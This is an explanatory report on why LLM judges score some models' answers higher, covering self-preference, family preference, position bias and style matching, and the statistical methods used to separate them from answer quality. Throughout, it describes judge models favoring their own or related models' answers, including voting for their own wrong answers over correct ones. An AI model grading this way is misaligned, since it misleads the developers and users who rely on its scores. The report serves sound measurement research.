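# Why LLM judges score some models' answers higher: style matching, reward-model inheritance, training-data overlap and self-recognition

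## What a judge score shift is and how a judge model is made

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts text, and an LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score or compare answers, usually ones written by other LLMs. Developers use LLM judges to rank models on leaderboards, pick training data and choose between two versions of a product, mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name and its first large test. It compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with thousands of human votes and found agreement above 80%, about the rate at which the human graders agreed with each other.

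That still leaves many disagreements, and some follow a pattern in which one judge scores an answer higher than another judge does because of which model wrote it. A score shift is a systematic change in the score of an answer of fixed quality that depends on the pairing of the judge and the author model (the model that wrote the answer). When a judge scores its own answers higher than their quality warrants, the shift is called self-preference. When it favors other models in its family in this way (for example, if Google's Gemma 3 27B favors the smaller Gemma 3 4B), the shift is called family preference. Either can be large enough to matter. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared GPT-5's grading on a medical benchmark with the majority verdict of five judges from different families. With GPT-5's average leniency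 subtracted, its own answers still scored about 4 points too high on a 100-point scale, and frontier models' scores often differ by less than that.

### Three formats for a verdict

The simplest request to a judge is to score one answer. The prompt contains a question, an answer and an instruction such as "rate this from 1 to 10", and the judge prints a number, often after a few lines of reasoning. Some researchers compute the score from the model's probabilities instead. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, weighted each rating from 1 to 5 by the probability that the judge assigned to it. This gives fractional scores and detects preferences too small to change the printed rating. A single score has no fixed reference point, so one judge's 7 may be equivalent to another's 5.

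Pairwise comparison avoids the scale. The judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This requires many comparisons, since twelve models make 66 pairs for every question. The verdict also depends heavily on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the two very similar answers to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 23.8%. A common remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict.

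In the third format, the judge works through a rubric, a list of criteria, and returns yes or no on each. A program could check some criteria, such as "no commas", but others need judgement. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, gives each criterion a value between −10 and +10. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that an answer's score is the total value of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points in the rubric. Suppose a rubric has three criteria: +7 for telling the patient to call an ambulance, +3 for asking about allergies and −5 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that meets the first and the last scores (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2. If the judge overlooks the unsafe dose, the score becomes 0.7, so a single wrong verdict can change a score greatly. Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference on penalty criteria like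 this one than on positive ones.

In this report, "rubric" always means a list of criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word for a list of score options from which the judge picks one, and shows that judges then favour options in certain positions, much as in a multiple-choice test.

The judging format affects the size of the shift. On IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether instructions were followed, Pombal and colleagues measured clearly stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison than in the other two formats. They suggest that a judge can recognize its own answer more easily when it sees another model's answer alongside it.

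### Severity, quality and interaction

Let several judges each grade answers from several author models on the same questions. The score that judge $j$ gives to author model $c$ then breaks into parts:

$$\text{score}(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc} + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $a_j$ is judge severity, which is negative for a judge that gives all models low scores and positive for a lenient one. The term $b_c$ is the general quality of the author model's answers, as scored by all the judges together. The term $\gamma_{jc}$ is the judge-author interaction, which is what remains apart from random variation between questions and runs. By convention, the $a_j$ sum to zero, the $b_c$ sum to zero, and the $\gamma_{jc}$ sum to zero for each judge and for each author model. Without these constraints the values would not be unique, because one could add a point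 to every $a_j$, subtract a point from $\mu$ and describe the same data. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition for a panel of four open-weight model families.

An invented example with two models, A and B, each of which grades both, shows how it works. Leave out the noise.

| | Answers by A | Answers by B | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
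| Judge B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Author's mean | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

Judge A puts author A two points ahead of author B. Judge B puts them level. The difference of the two differences is

$$(8-6)-(6-6)=2.$$

Severity cancels within each bracket because both scores come from the same judge. Subtracting one bracket from the other also cancels author quality, since both brackets contain the same two authors. This leaves only the interaction terms, $\gamma_{AA}-\gamma_{AB}-\gamma_{BA}+\gamma_{BB}=2$.

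If judge B were harsher and took three points off both of its scores, its row would become 3 and 3, and the result would still be 2. If author A were stronger and both judges gave it an extra point, the result would be (9 − 6) − (7 − 6), which is again 2. A judge's overall harshness and an author's overall quality can neither change the interaction nor create one. For example, if judge A gives 8 and 6 while judge B gives 5 and 3, the interaction is (8 − 6) − (5 − 3) = 0. Judge A looks self-serving here because it gave its own answers the highest score in the table, three points above what judge B gave them, but judge B's harshness and author A's quality fully explain the scores.

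A nonzero interaction does not establish self-preference, though. The first table could arise because judge A inflates its own answers by two points. It could equally arise because judge B inflates its own by two, since a judge B without favouritism would have given 6 and 4. Or author A may really be two points better, and judge B may be too inaccurate to detect the difference. The zero-sum convention splits the interaction evenly and credits each judge with +0.5 for its own answers, but this split does not show which explanation is correct. Telling them apart requires an outside measure of answer quality, and preferably more than two judges.

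A judge's severity can hide an interaction as well as mimic one. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising physicians and then had all eight grade all the answers, without names attached. Each judge saw the eight answers to a question together, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other seven judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Terra probably gives low scores in general. Ranking removes the effect of that severity because every judge has the same eight places to assign.

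Pairwise comparison has the same useful property. Each comparison splits one point between two answers, so in a balanced design every judge's average is exactly one half. As Awuni and colleagues point out, $a_j$ therefore drops out, though author quality remains. Severity needs attention when using raw scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that changing the judge model could move leniency (the share of a judge's errors that let a wrong answer pass) by up to 56 percentage points.

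### How a model is made

In most evaluations, the judge is an ordinary assistant model with a grading prompt, and the author model was made by a similar process. If scores depend on which judge is paired with which author model, the natural place to look for a cause is something in that process that links the two.

Production begins with pretraining. The developer feeds a network an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its weights so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) as well as possible. The result can continue a text, and it can also assign a probability to any text that somebody else wrote. This gives a measure that comes up constantly in work on judges, the judge-side likelihood of an answer:

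$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_j(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the answer and $p_j$ is the judge's probability for each one. It is the average log-probability per token. A high value means that the judge finds the text easy to predict; researchers also call this low perplexity.

Everything after pretraining is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which is more next-token prediction, but on a much smaller collection of requests paired with good answers. The model learns its style from these answers, including how long to make a response, whether to use bullet points, and how to hedge or refuse. If another model wrote the example answers, the model being trained learns that model's style.

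Next the developer collects preferences. Annotators, human or machine, see two answers to a request and mark the better one. From these choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a number $r$, under the assumption that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The reward model learns whatever predicts the annotators' choices. If they tended to pick the longer answer, $r$ increases with length, whether or not the extra length made answers more helpful.

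Preference optimisation then trains the assistant to give answers that earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the recorded preferences. Two assistants trained this way can still favour similar answers, because they may share preference data, example answers or pretraining text.

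Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can happen at several of these points. It is a cheap way to build a capable small model, but its use makes it hard to say whether a judge is unrelated to the models it scores. Pombal and colleagues concede in a footnote that most models are probably related to some degree through distillation or similar training data, and that how to measure this is an open question.

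### Four candidate causes

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the interaction. In style matching, the judge gives extra credit to answers whose wording, length and layout resemble what it would have written. Models get these habits mostly from instruction tuning and preference optimisation. In reward-model inheritance, the author model learned to produce what a certain reward model scores highly, and the judge learned the same preferences from that reward model or a close relative. In training-data overlap, the two models learned from the same text, or one learned from text that the other's family generated. Preference leakage is the score inflation that results when the judge is related to the model that generated an author model's synthetic training data. In self-recognition, the judge can tell its own outputs from other text and scores them higher for that reason. The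 term does not imply that the model has any concept of itself.

These causes can easily all be present at once. A start-up might distil a small model from a large one and then use the large one to grade it. The two models share training data, and the small one has copied the large one's layout and phrasing. Because the copied answers came from a model that had already been through preference optimisation, they also carry over its reward model's preferences. The judge may well classify the small model's text as its own. One cause can also work through another. Panickssery and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises its own text by its verbosity. In that case, a study that controlled for verbosity would remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

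### Three grades of claim

Claims about these causes come in different strengths, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The weakest evidence for a cause is an association, where the score shift is larger when some measured property is larger. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, judges assigned an average log-probability of −0.69 per token to answers from their own family and −1.38 to answers from other families, or roughly a one-in-two chance per token compared with one in four. When the regression controlled for likelihood, the coefficient for shared family fell from 0.299 to 0.116. The association is strong, but Awuni and colleagues decline to call it causal because a third factor could make an answer both easier to predict and more highly rated.

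To show an effect by intervention, a researcher changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and measures the change in score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten judges rate sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale, telling them either that they had chosen the set themselves or that another language model had. For identical sets, the "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points, depending on the criterion. The label caused the difference, since little else could have. But most evaluations carry no label, so this result does not explain why a judge favours its own answers when nobody has told it whose they are.

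A pathway is demonstrated when evidence shows that something in a model's making gave it a property, that the property moves the judge's score, and that blocking the property without changing answer quality removes the shift. Panickssery and colleagues provided part of this evidence for self-recognition. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and self-preference rose as recognition improved. But fine-tuning also changes other things in a model, and the researchers say their experiments support the causal hypothesis without fully validating it. They also leave open whether recognising a particular summary causes the judge to score it higher. One test they propose is to paraphrase the summaries until the judge no longer recognises them, then measure self-preference again.

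Outsiders can look for associations in almost any model, and with access to the prompt they can also run some interventions. Causes that arise in training are harder to study because developers of commercial models seldom publish their preference data or reward models. To study the earliest causes, researchers mostly have to train the judge and the author model themselves.

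## Separating a real shift from answer quality and judge error

The most obvious sign of a shift, a judge often picking its own answers, is poor evidence of one. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven models solved 500 maths problems and then compared their own solutions with those of seven other models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B picked its own solution 55% of the time, and Google's Gemma 2 9B did so 15% of the time. This gap doesn't by itself show that Qwen favors its own work more, because Qwen also solves more of the problems, so a fair judge would often pick its solutions too.

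A judge can appear to prefer its own answers because they are better, because the order of the answers influences it, or because, on hard questions, it makes mistakes unrelated to who wrote each answer.

### Comparing judges on the same author

Awuni and colleagues designed their panel so that differences in quality between the answering models would cancel out. Four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) supplied both the answers and the judges. Each of the four judges compared all six pairings of the families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own output, so any favoritism here is a preference for the judge's own family.

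An answer scores 1 if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both and 0.5 if the verdicts conflict. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average score that judge family $j$ gives to answers from author family $c$. Every judge's overall average is one half, so the four averages in its row sum to 2.

The natural way to look for favoritism is along the row, by asking whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the other three:

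$$R_f = P(f,f)-\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c\neq f}P(f,c)$$

In the decomposition from the previous section, severity is zero here and the overall average is 0.5, so $P(f,f)=0.5+b_f+\gamma_{ff}$. The quality terms sum to zero, as do the interaction terms in each row, so the judge's other three averages must sum to $1.5-b_f-\gamma_{ff}$. Subtracting a third of that gives

$$R_f=\tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f+\gamma_{ff}).$$

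The row contrast includes author quality, $b_f$, even though it is supposed to measure bias. It also doesn't use the other judges' verdicts. Since the row sums to 2, the contrast reduces to $(4P(f,f)-2)/3$, which is the judge's support for its own family on a different scale.

Awuni and colleagues instead go down the column. They hold the author family fixed and ask whether its own judge supports it more than the other judges do:

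$$C_f = P(f,f)-\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)=\tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

Every term now contains the same $b_f$, which cancels. The interaction terms in a column sum to zero, so those for the other three judges sum to $-\gamma_{ff}$ and average $-\gamma_{ff}/3$. Subtracting this average from $\gamma_{ff}$ gives the factor of 4/3 in the family's lift.

| Author family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three | Lift (column) | Row contrast |
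|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

(Llama's lift is 0.001 off the subtraction because of rounding.)

Qwen's and Yi's judges both score their own family 0.076 higher than the other judges do, but their row contrasts differ because of answer quality. Qwen's judge gives Qwen 0.620 and the other three families a total of 1.380, or 0.460 each on average. Its row contrast is therefore 0.160, which makes it look like the most biased judge by far, but the other judges also give Qwen a high score of 0.544. Yi's judge gives Yi 0.497 and the other families 0.501 on average, for a row contrast of −0.004, while the other judges give Yi only 0.421. Quality adds 0.084 to Qwen's row contrast and subtracts 0.080 from Yi's.

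The same thing happens across the panel. The correlation with each family's Bradley-Terry ability is 0.95 for row contrasts and −0.24 for lifts. Bradley-Terry ability is a strength rating fitted to the pairwise verdicts with the formula that reward models use.

The four lifts average 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084). The row contrasts have the same average because the quality terms cancel across the four families. So the mistaken estimator still detects family preference in the panel as a whole, but attributes it to the wrong families.

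The direction of this result is fairly robust, but its size is less so. A rerun with smaller judges at full numerical precision gave 0.066. Removing Qwen from the judges cut the figure to 0.037, and 72 alternative analyses produced values from 0.039 to 0.231. Awuni and colleagues compare the 6.7 percentage points with the gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for instruction following. The median gap there was 1.09 points, although a lift and a leaderboard win rate measure different things.

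### What the human check can rule out

A positive lift doesn't establish which judges are right, since Yi's judge may detect merits in Yi's answers that the others miss. Awuni and colleagues tried to address this with human verdicts. Three researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. One of them failed quality criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs, 248 of which had complete results from all four judges. In a regression on these 248 pairs, the odds of a vote for an answer were about 45% higher when it came from the judge's own family (a coefficient of 0.370 in log-odds). Adding the human verdict to the regression, to control for quality as humans see it, did not shrink the effect, and the coefficient rose slightly to 0.382.

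This is weaker support than it seems. When humans preferred Qwen's answer to Yi's, Qwen's judge is related to the preferred answer and Yi's judge to the rejected one. Every pair works this way, so human preference and family relationship are uncorrelated by design, and adding the human verdict could hardly have changed the coefficient whatever the humans thought. A more informative test would compare how much judges favor related models' answers when humans preferred those answers and when humans rejected them. A lift mainly for the preferred answers would partly reflect good judgment, while an equal lift for the rejected ones would look much more like favoritism.

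The human labels are also noisy, since the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge that smaller differences in quality could remain.

### Position bias

The panel's judges contradicted themselves on 55.4% of comparisons when the order of the answers changed. If an uncertain judge independently picks a given answer with probability $p$ on each showing, the chance of conflicting verdicts is $2p(1-p)$, which peaks at 50% when $p = 0.5$. Gemma's judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, so uncertainty alone can't explain its reversals.

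If a judge ignores content and picks the first answer with probability $q$, its verdicts conflict whenever it picks the same slot in both orders, which happens with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Gemma's reversal rate corresponds to $q\approx0.88$. Yi's rate of 53.4% is also above the limit, while Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) could be noisy or mildly biased toward a position.

Running both orders prevents this habit from creating a lift, because each answer gets half a point when the verdict flips with the order. The habit can still hide a lift, because the half points also cancel any real preference on those pairs. On pairs with consistent verdicts, the panel's lift was 0.211, about three times the headline figure. Awuni and colleagues warn against reading this as the true size, because selecting consistent verdicts also changes the mix of judges, since Qwen contributes many more stable pairs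 than Gemma.

Using a single judge and a single order gives no such protection. A Gemma-only panel disagreed with the balanced four-judge panel on 58.3% of comparisons. Most of Gemma's choices followed the order in which the answers were presented, but the disagreement could easily be mistaken for extreme family bias.

### Checkable answers

The panel measures author quality by its own judges' opinions, so if all four families liked the same bad habit, the estimator would treat that habit as quality. Tasks with checkable answers provide an independent standard. Chen, Wei and colleagues based their study on such tasks, using the maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and programming problems from MBPP+, which uses test cases to check whether the code works.

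They kept only comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct. If both are correct, a judge can choose only on style, and if both are wrong, there is no right verdict to give. A vote for one's own correct answer is legitimate self-preference. A vote for one's own wrong answer over a correct one is harmful self-preference. The two measures are

$$\text{legitimate}=\Pr(\text{own answer correct}\mid\text{judge picks own}),$$

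$$\text{harmful}=\Pr(\text{judge picks own}\mid\text{own wrong, other correct}).$$

On MATH500, 97.3% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were legitimate, but its harmful rate on the same problems was 86.2%. The first figure is the share of its votes for itself in which its answer was correct. The second is how often it voted for itself when its answer was wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 90 comparisons and wrong in 10, and it picks its own answer in 88 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. Then 88 of its 96 votes for itself are legitimate, or 92%, and its harmful rate is 80%. Because a strong model is usually right, most of its votes for itself can be legitimate even if it rarely notices when it's wrong.

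Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that were better at a task tended to have a higher harmful rate. The trend was clear on maths and MMLU but weaker on code. The researchers see this as a safety problem because more capable models seem more confident in their own mistakes.

The difference between the 86% and the raw 55% isn't reliable evidence of bias. The 86% is an average over seven opponents, and the rate against five of them was exactly 100%, which suggests a handful of cases each. The harmful rates also seem to come from a different tally than the raw preference rates. The small Qwen2.5-3B picked its own solution over GPT-4o's in six of the 500 problems (1.2%), but its harmful rate against GPT-4o was 36%. For six votes to produce that rate, GPT-4o would have to have solved only about 16 of the problems the small model got wrong, which is hard to believe.

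The opponent's identity also matters a great deal. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B's harmful rate was 20.7% when the correct answer came from GPT-4o and 100% when it came from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B. A judge that always favored its own text would not show this pattern. When a tiny model is right and a large one is wrong, the tiny model may well have guessed or explained its answer badly, giving the judge little reason to believe it.

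### Gold judges and the DBG score

Most chatbot requests have no answer key. For these, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined verdict of three "gold judges", GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as a stand-in for true quality. None of the three belongs to the model families under test. The DBG score (for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give those same answers.

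The formal version starts from the reward-model formula. Let $\delta$ be the true quality gap between the judge's answer and its opponent's, and let $b$ be the bonus the judge adds to its own. Then

$$\text{DBG}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\big].$$

For a small bonus, the DBG score is roughly the average $b$ times the slope of $\sigma$. The slope is steepest when the answers are equally good and nearly flat when one is far better. A bonus of 0.5 raises a win rate of 50% to 62%, but raises one of 95% only to 97%. Two judges with the same bias can therefore have very different DBG scores if one judge's own answers are compared with those of weaker models.

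On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0% and the gold judges gave them 54.5%. By the gold judges' standard, Qwen slightly underrated itself, and the disagreement came from Llama, which overrated its own answers by 4.5 points. Without the gold judges, the disagreement could be mistaken for Qwen inflating its own score.

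On 100 prompts, human annotators gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a 63% win rate against its 8B version, and the gold judges gave it 66%. But the humans and gold judges agreed on only 74% of individual prompts. That level of disagreement is tolerable for a DBG score, which uses the totals, but more worrying for any method that needs to know which particular answers lost.

A regression can do a similar job with raw scores. The general idea is to predict each score from the judge's severity and a quality label, then see whether answers by the judge itself, or by its family, score higher than predicted. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses labels from a third party to control for quality and reports family bias after this adjustment. If a label misses part of an answer's quality, however, the missing part can end up in the estimate of bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really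 Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) also objects that the method does not separate votes a judge's own answers deserved for being better from votes they did not deserve.

### When the judge simply can't tell

An outside standard corrects for answer quality but not for judge error. A judge that picks winners by coin toss has no preference for its own answers, but it gives them a win rate of 50%, and if they deserve 8%, its DBG score is 42%. Chen, Wang and colleagues found a DBG score of 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and 2.1% for the 14B version, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the opponent each time. They conclude that larger models are less biased, but the small model's high score could also come from random judging.

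Roytburg and colleagues split the bias in a way that makes the problem visible. Let $A$ be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is really the better one, $h$ the rate at which it votes for itself when its answer is worse, and $l$ the rate when its answer is better. Then

$$\text{bias}=(1-A)\,h-A\,(1-l).$$

The first term is unearned credit and the second is merit the judge failed to recognise. For the coin-tosser with $A=0.08$, the difference is 0.92 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.42. For a strong judge with $A=0.9$, $h=0.8$ and $l=0.95$, it is 0.08 − 0.045 = 0.035. The two 2025 studies seem to disagree about model size because strong judges rarely lose, which keeps their DBG scores small, while the harmful rate is calculated only from the losses.

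Either way, $h$ is hard to interpret by itself. The questions a judge answered wrongly are ones it finds difficult, and on difficult questions it may vote almost at random. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ask how often the judge votes for somebody else's losing answer to the same question. Let $s_J(x,o_J,o_R)$ be the probability that judge $J$ prefers its own answer $o_J$ to a reference answer $o_R$, averaged over both orders. Find another model $K$ whose answer $o_K$ also lost to $o_R$, and swap it in:

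$$T=\mathbb{E}_x\big[s_J(x,o_J,o_R)-s_J(x,o_K,o_R)\big]$$

The average covers questions on which both answers lost. If several other models qualify, their results are averaged together. A paired t-test then checks whether $T$ is above zero.

This changes the picture a good deal, as some examples from the results show. The middle column follows from the other two.

| Judge and dataset | Votes for its own losing answer | Votes for a peer's losing answer | Excess for its own |
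|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| GPT-4, XSum | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Gemma's scores of 43.5 and 22.9 are on different scales, so the lower number doesn't by itself show a fall. The first is a voting rate, which would be 50 if the model voted at random, and the second is a difference between two rates, which would be 0. Gemma voted for its own losing answers about twice as often as for other models' losing answers, which is strong evidence of self-preference. The smallest Qwen model voted roughly at random. On the reading-comprehension test QuALITY, Qwen2.5-7B voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for its own.

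The results cover 54 combinations of judge and dataset, reproducing the set-ups of four earlier papers. In 28 combinations, judges preferred their own losing answers significantly more than the baseline, when chance alone would produce about three such results. In 21, the excess over the baseline was zero or negative. Self-preference therefore remains after accounting for the baseline, though in a rather different set of judges than the raw rates would suggest.

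### What the 89.6% measures

The best-known number from this work is 89.6%, but the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. According to the abstract, the results that remain significant cover 89.6% of self-preference. According to the introduction, the judge's uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of self-preference, which would leave about a tenth unexplained by uncertainty.

The results fit the introduction. For each combination, the paper lists the relative drop from the first column above to the last, for example 47.4% for Gemma on AlpacaEval. The plain average of these drops is 89.6% without the four combinations that use news summaries, and 93.5% with them. So in the average combination, judges voted for a peer's losing answer about 90% as often as for their own.

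That is useful to know, but it doesn't mean that 90% of self-preference is an artifact. A judge that votes for its own losing answers 60% of the time and for other models' losing answers 40% of the time has a large bias of 20 points. Going from 60% to 20 points is a relative drop of 67%, because most of the original 60% was never bias. The average also gives a combination with 20 questions the same weight as one with over 2,000, and drops of more than 100% (from judges that prefer the peer's answer) offset smaller ones.

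The baseline also raises doubts about a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason step by step before giving a verdict. When Chen, Wei and colleagues tried this, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate on MATH500 fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. But the judge may simply have found its mistake by working through the problem again, so better judging could explain the drop without any change in self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues tested reasoning against their baseline, it raised the same model's excess on MATH500 from 9.4 to 18.9 points but lowered it on MMLU from 10.3 to −4.8.

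Subtracting a peer's result can also remove a real preference. If a judge prefers a layout that both it and the peer use, it will favor both models' losing answers, and the subtraction will cancel the preference. The same applies to a judge's preference for its own model family when the peer belongs to that family, although excluding such peers changed the results little. A zero excess therefore means that the judge favors its own answers no more than similar models' answers, though it may still favor both over other models' answers.

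### Are the wrong answers equally wrong?

The baseline matches answers that lost to the same reference, but those answers can still differ in how convincing they are. One wrong solution may contain a single slip in the last line, while another is nonsense from the start. The excess will exaggerate self-preference if a judge's own losing answers tend to be more convincing than its peers', and understate it if they tend to be less convincing.

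GPT-4's results on XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, suggest that this happens. GPT-4 preferred its peers' losing summaries to the reference 70% of the time, and its own only 47% of the time. If GPT-4 merely lacked self-preference, these rates would be equal. It seems likelier that the losing summaries from its peers, Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, were better than GPT-4's than that GPT-4 dislikes its own summaries, though it may. GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, and its win-or-lose labels don't show by how much.

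To defend the matching, Roytburg and colleagues show that judges and their peers have similar overall win rates, with a correlation of 0.85. This makes a large mismatch in general ability less likely, but it is only weak evidence that two particular wrong answers are equally tempting. They also find that the entropy of a judge's vote, a measure of its uncertainty, is about the same for a peer's losing answer as for its own. But an 80% vote and a 20% vote have the same entropy, so a judge could strongly favor its own answers without any difference in entropy.

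Matching answers by how plausible they seem to the judge is even harder. Suppose a judge mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia. It answers "Sydney" and later picks that answer over "Canberra". Another model's answer, "Melbourne", is just as wrong, but the judge detects that error and picks "Canberra". With this baseline, the difference would count as self-preference, even though the judge would have picked "Sydney" no matter who wrote it.

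Roytburg and colleagues ran a check that kept only peers that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the maths, MMLU and programming tasks, the excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points. For Qwen2.5-32B it barely changed, and for Llama-3.3-70B it rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Taken at face value, these results mean the judges favor something in their own answers besides the conclusion, perhaps the reasoning or the wording. But the averages in this check don't match the main results. Gemma-2-27B has a positive excess on all three tasks in the main results but an average of −6.8 here, and even a weighted average of three positive numbers can't be negative.

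Open-ended questions often have no final answer to check against, and Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less reliable for them. They suggest replacing win-or-lose labels with rubrics, which would at least show how much worse the losing answer was.

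## Style matching

"Style bias" can mean that judges in general score certain kinds of presentation higher, such as markdown (markup for headings, bullet points and bold text), or that each judge scores text higher when it resembles its own. Only the second could cause self-preference. A bias that all judges share equally raises an author model's scores by the same amount from every judge, so it becomes part of the quality term $b_c$ and cancels when one compares judges.

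Suppose author A formats every answer in markdown, author B writes plain prose, and the content is equally good. If both judges add one point for markdown, they overrate author A by the same amount, and the difference of differences from the first section is (1 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 0. If judge A adds a full point and judge B adds only 0.2, the result is (1 − 0) − (0.2 − 0) = 0.8, and the judges seem to favor their own answers. If judge B adds the full point and judge A adds 0.2, the result is −0.8, and each judge seems to favor the other's answers.

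Differences in how much judges reward a stylistic feature are enough to create an interaction between judge and answering model, but it looks like self-preference only if those differences match how much the judges use the feature themselves. Style matching is the claim that judges that reward a feature more also tend to use it more in their own answers.

### Markdown, length and hype

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, directly measured judges' preference for markdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Five judges compared the versions in both orders and could declare a tie. The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Soumik also tested length, using pairs in which one version had padding but no new facts.

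| Judge | Markdown minus prose | Longer minus shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people, one of them Soumik, chose between the versions on 30 of the pairs to test whether human readers also prefer markdown. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it on 97% of the same pairs and GPT-4o on 53%. Llama picked markdown on 73% and prose on only 3%, and called the rest ties, which the human annotators never did. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown about 96% of the time.

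Soumik concludes that four of the five judges are biased. That is probably right for these pairs, but two people can't establish what readers in general prefer. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what one would expect if they had chosen independently. Part of the score may also reflect good judgment, since Soumik acknowledges that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. Claude always chose markdown for maths questions but had no net preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o leaned towards prose (−0.45).

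The interaction between judge and author model depends more on how judges differ than on their average preference. A model that uses a lot of markdown gains much more from a Gemini judge than from GPT-4o, and a wordy one gains from Llama but not from Claude. With 50 length pairs, Claude's −0.12 could easily be noise, but the gap between it and Llama is large. These preferences help a judge's own family only if that family writes in the preferred style, so a style-matching explanation requires evidence that Gemini models use more markdown than GPT-4o and that Llama models write longer answers than Claude.

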